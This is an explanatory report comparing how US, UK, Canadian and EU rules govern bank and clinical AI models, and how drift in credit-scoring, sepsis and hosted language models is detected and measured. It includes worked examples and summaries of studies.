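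### What the American guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on bank models in use since 2011. The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A machine-learning score that predicts whether a borrower will default is therefore a model. Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet doesn't count, and neither does software that only follows fixed rules, such as rejecting every applicant under 18. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares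 this definition with the old one, which also included methods based on mathematical theories and did not require complexity.

How closely a bank should monitor a model depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which can be measured by portfolio size. As for purpose, models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. If a bank tests a scoring model on a few hundred car loans, it might call the model immaterial and only monitor its performance. If it then uses the same model for $6 billion of loans, the model needs much closer oversight, although nobody has changed it. Product law has no real equivalent, because the MDR does not put the X-ray program in a higher risk class when more hospitals buy it.

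The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who know the subject and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. They can be bank employees. The 2011 text detailed how to keep them separate from the model's developers, including through pay and reporting lines. Under the new text, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. A small team may find this sensible, but it makes it easier for a bank to have a model checked by close colleagues of its developers.

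### Validation and monitoring

Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, assumptions and data. A machine-learning model may have little theory to examine, so the bank can instead measure how interpretable it is or compare it with other models.

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model estimated that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, the bank should consider whether to adjust or rebuild it. This analysis lags behind a model that is retrained every month, because the bank will have retrained it twelve times before it knows how January's loans performed over a full year.

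Ongoing monitoring, the third part, is the one that deals with drift. The bank evaluates whether the model performs as expected given possible changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". These changes all happen outside the model, so a bank that follows SR 26-2 would look for drift that rules triggered by updates miss. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to its output.

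The guidance sets no figures, so each bank chooses its own measures and its own limits for acceptable performance. One such measure is the population stability index, which compares today's applicants with those the model was built on. Orrick notes that the agencies removed the 2011 text's detailed discussions of early warning metrics, parallel checks on outcomes and analysis of cases where staff override a model. The 2011 text also called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the bank decide how often.

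Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If there is an urgent business need, a bank may use the model before validation, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when validation happens, but it doesn't specify whether each retraining needs its own validation. A bank could validate its monthly retraining procedure once and then check each new version against set limits, much as an American device maker does under a change plan. Unlike the device maker, the bank would not need anyone's approval for the limits.

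Under the guidance, banks should also look at their models together, because they may share data or assumptions or depend on one another's output. A bank can do this more easily than the two vendors in CERRE's hospital example, since it can keep an inventory of all its models and see which ones feed others.

This is harder with models bought from vendors. A vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methods, but the bank is still expected to understand the model's design, validate it and monitor its results. The guidance puts no duties on vendors, so a bank that wants notice of updates has to get it into the contract. In September 2026, the agencies proposed a new version of their separate guidance on suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

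### How far the guidance reaches

According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance should be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion previously. Smaller organisations with many complex models or unusual activities are not exempt.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance in SR 26-2. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never compared its loan score with actual defaults can't object just because the bank departed from the guidance. The examiner would have to argue that the omission was unsafe in itself, which is harder before the bank has lost money.

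Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general. If a bank rejects creditworthy women because of a model's score, it loses some profitable loans, but the applicants bear most of the harm. American fair-lending law separately prohibits such discrimination. The new guidance adds little on this point, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance as well as financial safety.

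### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. Footnote 3 excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should determine the controls for them through their general risk management. The guidance's principles apply to other kinds of AI, so they cover an ordinary machine-learning score.

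The guidance may therefore apply to only part of a single loan decision. Suppose a bank adds a language model that reads applicants' account statements and estimates their stable income for the loan score. The guidance covers the score but not the language model, even though the vendor may update the language model at any time and each update could change who gets a loan. Auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models and into the reserves that banks hold against expected losses, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker.

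Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies might need a different approach. In the meantime, she expected banks' other risk management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI. These were her personal views.

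Critics object that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also an opinion article, accepts that the 2011 rules fitted language models badly. Its main concern is agents that work in a chain, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. The old guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but it is unclear who would fill those roles for the whole chain.

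The agencies' reason is less persuasive because SR 26-2 mostly contains general principles, such as comparing a model's output with real outcomes, rather than detailed tests that new technology could make obsolete. These principles apply to a language model about as well as to a loan score. Still, banks had reason to fear that examiners would treat even general principles as rules. According to the same article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label.

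The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* suggests that continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and automatic cut-offs could compensate for less certainty before deployment. This approach suits models that vendors change often, but it depends on the bank noticing a failure and acting in time. A bank may not learn for months that it has been refusing people it should have accepted.

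In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published it.

The OCC has meanwhile filled part of the gap on its own. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), titled with the current administration's term for AI, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November. The OCC (2026) considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The framework expressly includes credit decisions. Examiners should scrutinize a system more closely the more damage its failure could do and the more freedom it has to act. A simple program that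 can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework says a bank may reassess a system after a material change and adapt its validation to how fast the system changes and whether a vendor updates it continuously. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These steps are optional because the framework creates no expectations for banks. However, it brings back some of the principles that footnote 3 had excluded seven months earlier, at least as questions an examiner can ask.

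By June, before the framework existed, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Most of those banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the state material may matter more to them than SR 26-2. A group of attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

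### The UK and Canada

Britain and Canada have not made the same exclusion. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to manage the risk of all their models, including those used for other purposes. When assessing a model's complexity, they should consider how easily people can interpret it and whether its design or data could introduce bias.

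Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Smaller institutions can apply it in proportion to their size and risk, but it has no asset threshold like the American one.

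A bank that used the language model that reads account statements in all three countries would have to include it in its model risk process in London and Toronto, but could rely on its general controls in New York. A large bank may well apply the strictest version everywhere to avoid running three systems, and the American exclusion would then make little difference to it.

### Credit scores and fraud detection under the AI Act

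In the EU, the loan score is high-risk under Annex III, point 5(b), of the AI Act, which covers AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The reasons, set out in Recital 58, are that a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a telephone contract, and that it can repeat old patterns of discrimination. Point 5(b) applies only to natural persons, so a model that rates companies falls outside it. A bank can't use the Article 6(3) exception for low-risk systems for the loan score, because scoring a person involves profiling.

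Point 5(b) excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Recital 58 describes fraud detection in financial services as something EU law provides for. Another argument for the exclusion is that banks have to retrain their fraud models quickly as criminals change their methods. But an applicant whom a fraud model wrongly flags may lose the loan, just like one with a low credit score, and the AI Act's rules on bias, accuracy and human oversight don't protect the flagged applicant.

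The distinction depends on what the model's output is used for, so an update can remove it. Suppose a bank starts feeding its fraud model's output into the loan score because applicants with suspicious patterns also default more often. The output now helps to evaluate creditworthiness, so the exclusion probably no longer covers that use. The engineers might miss this legal effect because they see the change as only one more input to the score.

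A bank that develops and uses its own score is both provider and deployer. If it planned the monthly retraining in its first assessment, an ordinary new version is not a substantial modification. When a bank buys a score, the vendor is normally the provider.

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking rules across the EU, compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and described the two bodies of law as complementary. It expected banks to need some effort to combine them but saw no immediate need for new guidelines. However, a comparison of requirements can miss timing conflicts, in which a bank could eventually meet both laws but one requires a correction sooner than the other allows it. Such conflicts are most likely to arise under bank capital law.

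### Permission to change a capital model

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, so that losses fall on them before they reach depositors. In simplified form:

minimum capital = 8% × sum of (each loan × its risk weight)

Under the standard method, the law sets the risk weights. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can instead use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate usually means a lower risk weight and less capital. If a model reduces a portfolio's risk-weighted amount from €4 billion to €3.9 billion, the minimum capital requirement falls from €320 million to €312 million. A bank therefore has a reason to prefer a model that produces low risk estimates, and Article 143 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires the supervisor's prior permission for any material change to the model. For the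 largest banks in the euro area, the supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB).

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 sets out which changes are material. It combines numerical thresholds with lists of changes that belong in a category regardless of the thresholds.

| Fall in risk-weighted amount caused by the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 15% for the loans the model covers, or at least 1.5% for the bank's total credit risk | Get permission before using the change |
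| At least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months in advance |
| Less than this, or an increase | Report afterwards, at least once a year |

These thresholds come from the 2014 regulation. The EBA has since consulted on revising it to fit the EU's 2024 capital reform, so a bank has to check which criteria apply on the date of its change.

The lists matter more for a retrained score. A change to the criteria for rating borrowers, or to the weight of each criterion, is material if it significantly alters how the model ranks borrowers or spreads them across rating grades. Each bank defines in advance what counts as significant, so two banks could make the same correction to the same score and only the one with the lower threshold would need permission.

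Routine retraining may be exempt from these rules. According to a recital in the regulation, the supervisor approves the bank's methods, processes and systems, so keeping a model aligned with new data under those approved methods does not count as a change. This resembles the AI Act's treatment of planned changes. But the recital fits a simple model with a few coefficients better than a machine-learning score, where retraining on new data can change the ranking of thousands of borrowers. If a supervisor did not accept such retraining as alignment, the bank would have to classify every monthly version.

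The thresholds would then be a weak defence against gradual change. If monthly retraining lowered the risk-weighted amount by 1% each time, every change would stay below the 5% threshold, but the total fall after 17 months would be nearly 16%. The regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones, but it's less clear that 17 separate retrainings, each done in good faith, count as one change.

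The ECB's revised guide to internal models, from July 2025, has a section on machine learning for the first time. The ECB accepts these techniques in capital models but expects a bank to be able to explain them and to show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. A bank that retrains its capital model every month may find it hard to explain each new version, and it gains little from the retraining, because capital rules base the estimated probability of default on long-run averages. For consumer loans, these averages draw on at least five years of data, so one more month barely changes them. Frequent retraining is much more useful for deciding which loan applicants to accept.

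### One loan score with two uses

Suppose a bank in the euro area first uses a new credit-scoring model for consumer loans in January 2028, after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems begin. The bank retrains the model every month. It rejects applicants whose estimated chance of default is above 7%, and it has permission to use the same estimates to calculate its capital requirements. The figures are again invented.

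In June, the bank finds that the score puts the chance of default at 8% for women who have recently returned from parental leave, but only 5% of them default. The cause is an input that counts months without a full salary. If the bank removes this input and retrains the score, the estimate for these women falls to about 5%, and they get loans.

The correction reduces the portfolio's risk-weighted amount by 2.5%, which is below every threshold. However, it moves enough borrowers between grades to count as significant under the bank's own definition, so the change is material. The bank has to apply for permission, which can take months.

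Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act to correct it immediately. If the bias shows that the bank failed to meet the Act's data or accuracy requirements, the bank can't wait for the ECB while the score keeps rejecting creditworthy women. Equal-treatment law may require the bank to stop these rejections in any case. At first sight, the AI Act requires an immediate correction that the banking rules forbid.

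Article 20 lets the provider withdraw or disable the system instead of repairing the model. Article 143 restricts changes to the model behind the capital figures, but it does not require the bank to keep rejecting people because of a faulty score. The bank therefore has at least two ways to obey both laws.

| What the bank does | AI Act | Capital rules | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old score for both uses until it has permission | Breach | Complies | Creditworthy women still can't get loans |
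| Corrects the score for both uses at once | Complies | Breach | The capital figure comes from an unapproved model |
| Stops using the score for lending | Complies | Complies, at least for a short time | Staff must decide by hand or with an older model |
| Corrects a separate copy for lending and keeps the approved copy for capital | Complies | Complies if the bank can justify the difference | Two models to maintain and monitor |

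The last option is the most attractive, because lending continues and the women get fair decisions. But it is limited by the "use test" in Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which requires the ratings that determine capital to also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk. The test is meant to stop a bank from using one model to make its capital position look better and another to make its lending decisions. Under the Basel standards, the international agreement behind the EU rules, the estimates used for capital can differ from those used for lending if the bank documents the differences and shows that they are reasonable.

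A temporary difference that removes a known bias should be easy to justify, particularly if the bank tells its supervisor at the start. A permanent difference would be much harder to justify. If the bank kept retraining the lending copy every month and left the approved capital copy unchanged, the capital copy would eventually have little to do with real lending decisions and would fail the use test. The bank can use separate copies during the months when the ECB is considering its application, but it still needs the ECB's permission.

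The AI Act probably does not apply to the copy that only calculates capital. Recital 58 says that systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. But the binding text of point 5(b) makes an exception only for fraud detection, and a capital model for consumer loans does estimate people's creditworthiness, so the answer depends on how far a court would follow the recital. A single system used for both capital and lending is high-risk anyway because of its use in lending.

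The old copy can still leave the bank with too little capital. If the score overestimates the risk of one group but is right on average, it must underestimate the risk of others, and the bank may lend mostly to them. The bank can set aside extra capital until it has permission for the correction. The old copy can also affect prices, because many banks charge more for loans that require more capital. If this bank calculates its interest rates from the old copy, women returning from parental leave will get their loans but pay too much for them. To remove the bias from lending, the bank has to correct the estimates it uses for both prices and approvals.

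## How drift is detected and measured

Statisticians divide drift into three kinds. In their notation, x is a model's input, such as a chest X-ray, and y is the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether the lung has collapsed. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(y given x) how likely an outcome is for a particular input. The definitions below follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025).

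| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y given x) | A hospital buys a new scanner, and its images look different |
| Label shift | P(y), the outcome rates | P(x given y) | A hospital becomes a trauma centre and sees more collapsed lungs, which look the same as before |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the relation between them | P(x) | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same income and debts default more often |

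Covariate shift is common but not always harmful. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 breast-screening machines in the UK and found that their software and settings differed between sites and over time. It did not measure whether these differences made any AI less accurate.

Label shift mainly distorts a model's probability estimates. Suppose a lender's default rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while defaulters and reliable borrowers each look the same as before. The odds of default rise by the same factor, 2.25, for every applicant, so someone with an estimated risk of 5% now has a risk of about 11%. The model still ranks applicants correctly, and the lender can correct it by raising all its estimates.

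Concept drift is the most dangerous because it changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y given x), which is what the model has learned. Detecting it requires outcome data, because a monitor that tracks only the inputs and the model's scores will give the same readings as before if the inputs have not changed, however wrong the scores have become. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this on artificially altered datasets. Accuracy collapsed when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, but a detector based on inputs performed no better than it did with no change. Changing the outcome rates hardly affected accuracy, yet it often triggered the detector.

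In practice, the three kinds tend to occur together. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) describes a large Kenyan bank where, according to one of its data scientists, customers could raise their loan limits by using their accounts more often. Once customers learn this, account activity rises and becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

### The population stability index

Banks often look for drift with the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts its current applicants into bins, for example by credit score, and calculates:

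PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a bin and a is the actual share. Suppose the bank chose five bins that each held 20% of applicants when it built the model, and today's applicants have shifted towards the higher bins.

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
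| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Many banks would therefore respond to the result of 0.135 by examining the model more closely, but not by replacing it.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that fixed thresholds are unreliable because the population stability index also depends on the number of applicants and bins. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone pushes the index above 0.10 about a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, that almost never happens, so even a much lower value would be evidence of a real change. The index also becomes infinite if a bin that used to contain applicants is now empty.

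A more basic problem is that the index can be zero when the model has stopped working. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each bin still holds 20% of applicants. When the bank built the model, the default rates in the five bins, from safest to riskiest, were 2%, 4%, 7%, 12% and 25%. After an economic shock, they reverse to 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, so the bank is now lending to the people most likely to default. The index is still zero because the share of applicants in each bin hasn't changed. The overall default rate is also unchanged, at 10%, but the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, has fallen from 0.74 to 0.26.

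The index can also stay above its alert level indefinitely. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on 2008 loans from the American online lender Lending Club and monitored it on 1.37 million loans up to 2018. The index for the applicants' characteristics exceeded 0.50 in every later year. From 2012, all four of the study's monitors were already above their alert levels, so adding artificial errors to the applicants' data could not trigger further alerts. Solozobov also switched the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans, and no monitor's reading changed. None of the monitors used outcomes, so this result was certain in advance, but a bank relying on such monitors would also miss changes in outcomes.

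### Adding up small declines with CUSUM

When outcomes are available, a hospital or bank can test them as they arrive. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from 1954 that adds up small declines until they are too large to dismiss as chance. Suppose a group of hospitals checks 50 confirmed collapsed lungs a week and expects the X-ray program to miss five. It keeps a running total:

new total = old total + misses − 5 − 1, or zero if the result is negative

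The 1 is an allowance for ordinary variation. In the fourth week, the program starts to miss more cases.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

If the hospitals set the alarm to go off above 4, it goes off in week 5. If they set it to go off above 8, it goes off in week 7, after the program has missed another 17 collapsed lungs. But a single unlucky week with 11 misses would cause a false alarm at 4 and not at 8.

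*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off in 48 test runs on clinical risk models, in which the researchers introduced a decline and tracked a measure of fairness between patient groups. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms more than five-fold, but it also reduced the number of declines detected from 41 to 38 and raised the average delay from roughly 1,800 patients to 3,400. That average leaves out the declines that the monitor missed, so it understates the drawback of the higher threshold. The right setting depends on how much harm a delay causes and how many false alarms the staff can investigate.

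Retraining makes CUSUM results harder to interpret. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, a team that included FDA staff, simulated locked models and models that kept learning. After a small change in the patients, the learning model often corrected itself before CUSUM had enough evidence to raise an alarm. After a large change, the alarm usually came before the model had recovered. A missing alarm can therefore mean that a learning system has adapted or that the change was too small for the test to detect.

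### Outcomes that come late

Accuracy can be tested only once outcomes are known. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

In the meantime, a bank can use early signs such as missed payments. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) similarly suggests using a second model or a set of simple rules to estimate missing outcomes in medicine. These substitutes can drift too. If more borrowers miss one payment but then catch up, an early count of missed payments will make a sound model look bad.

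### Treatment that hides the outcome

A sepsis program warns doctors so that they can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose it raises 100 alerts and 40 of those patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. If the doctors prevent 20 of these cases, only 20 alerts will appear correct in the records, and the program's measured precision will be 20% instead of 40%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When the alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

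*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also do harm while staying accurate. For example, if a program predicts that a patient will not benefit from treatment and the doctors withhold it, the patient's decline will confirm the prediction.

There are several ways to correct for treatment, but none is fully satisfactory:

- The hospital could hide the program's output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them. This gives a reliable answer, but it becomes hard to justify once the program is part of normal care.
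- It could measure whether patients do better overall. An improvement might have other causes, though, and a lack of improvement might only mean that doctors ignore the alerts.
- It could monitor only untreated patients. Feng and colleagues showed in the 2022 study that this can work if the way doctors choose whom to treat meets certain conditions. But if doctors trust the program so much that they treat nearly everyone it flags, few high-risk patients remain to monitor. When the simulated change mainly affected those patients, high trust delayed the alarm considerably.
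- It could estimate how many cases the treatment prevented and add them back, as Ansari and colleagues propose. This corrected the figures in their simulations, but it requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing.

### Small groups of patients

A program can become worse for one group while its overall figures barely change. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in patients over 80, and a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a year in that group. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it can raise an alarm only when the program detects 15 or fewer of the 20 cases. A program with a sensitivity of 80% would detect that few only 37% of the time, so the hospital will probably miss the decline. With 200 cases, the hospital would detect the decline almost every time.

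Pooling data from many hospitals helps, but a problem with one hospital's scanner may disappear in the average. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the 5% level can expect, on average, one false alarm per round of testing even if nothing is wrong. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays when using CUSUM to track sensitivity within groups. The shifts were simulated, however, and a hospital with only a handful of cancers in a group would have much less data.

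### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a clinical prediction model in use involves the sepsis program from the records company Epic. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The program caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

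The study compared the program with Epic's claims, not with the program's earlier results at the same hospital, so it does not establish drift, though people often cite the case as an example. The program may have been poor there from the first day. If so, a monitor that used the first few months as its baseline would have found nothing wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also reports AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 between hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to test a program on its own patients before it starts looking for drift.

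Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when they set the new version to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital could fail at another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

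### Unchanged clinical models over time

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence of drift. The study followed four clinical programs in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares each program's original test with its results from the seventh month of use onwards. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the program's risk estimates are too extreme.

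| Program | AUC, original test | AUC, later use | Slope, original test | Slope, later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first two programs, the percentages became unreliable before the ranking did. During the first six months, their AUCs fell by only 0.01 while their slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. The decline was more closely associated with missing or delayed inputs, such as laboratory results that were not ready in time, than with changes in the patients' age or sex. A hospital can count missing inputs without waiting for outcomes.

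The study has a single author and doesn't identify the programs, so outsiders can't easily check it. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the programs worked. The first two programs prompt staff to act on high-risk patients, and if staff prevent the predicted event, high estimates will look exaggerated. This can't explain all of the decline, because the program that estimates risk from scans lost the most AUC even though it only displays its estimates in the radiology system.

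Monitoring inputs can be useful when the inputs change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and detected shifts in admissions, demographics and laboratory tests without using patient outcomes. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

None of this gives a general rate of decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against misusing an often-quoted finding that 91% of models degrade. That figure comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields, and it doesn't estimate how many clinical tools will get worse.

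### Credit and fraud models

The published evidence on credit comes mostly from public loan data, not from models banks currently use. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' estimates were wrong by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Shifting all the estimates upwards removed most of the error, as one would expect from label shift.

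Part of the increase in defaults may be an artifact of the data, which include only loans that had already ended. A recent loan is more likely to have ended early if the borrower defaulted. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase this explains. They also added artificial concept drift to test whether their checks would detect it. Only the largest amount produced a clear response, and only in some of the models. Smaller changes in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default could therefore have gone unnoticed.

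Fraud detection models can get worse even when they are retrained. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked several models over four successive periods using F1, a score that combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained models stayed 6% to 10% ahead of the one left unchanged, but they also got worse. Part of the fall may be due to fraud becoming rarer over the same periods, which makes a larger share of alarms false.

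### Language models that change behind the same name

When a company uses a language model over the internet, the supplier may change the model even if the company's inputs stay the same. The supplier might retrain it, compress it to save money or move it to different hardware. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this can happen while the model keeps the same dated version name, so the company may have no reason to test it again.

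*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for such changes. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for a reply of one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some suppliers also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the tester averages several replies from each of two dates and compares the averages. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two dates at random and checks how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, the model has probably changed.

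An hourly test costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods in the study. The researchers monitored 189 hosted models for over four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned the probabilities the test needs. For the others, *You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of text from different dates. Either approach can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse at the customer's task.

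The customer can find that out by running a fixed set of its own cases through the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of cases in which the two versions choose a different outcome. Suppose the bank whose language model reads account statements keeps 1,000 old statements for this purpose, and a new version changes the loan decision on 30 of them, or 3%. Staff can then examine those 30 by hand. If 15 applicants gained a loan and 15 lost one, the overall approval rate would stay the same and would not reveal the change. The count misses changes that leave the decision the same, such as a worse explanation to the applicant, so the bank has to check the quality of the answers separately.

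A single changed answer is weak evidence of drift, because language models can answer the same question differently by chance. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote database code that passed every check one day and code that failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the supplier made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation could also explain the result. Repeating each test case several times would help to distinguish between these explanations.

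Unlike a lender waiting for defaults, a customer can run these tests on the day of an update if it still has the old version's answers. But a fixed set of cases becomes dated as real cases change, so *RADE* recommends also testing each update on new ones. Someone first has to establish the right answers for those new cases.

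## Who must monitor for drift and report harm

A hospital that uses the X-ray program can measure its accuracy because its radiologists eventually read every image, but the company that makes the program can do so only if the hospital shares the results. Yet the AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the company and a lighter one to the hospital, and each can meet its duty while the program slowly gets worse.

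### The provider's monitoring plan

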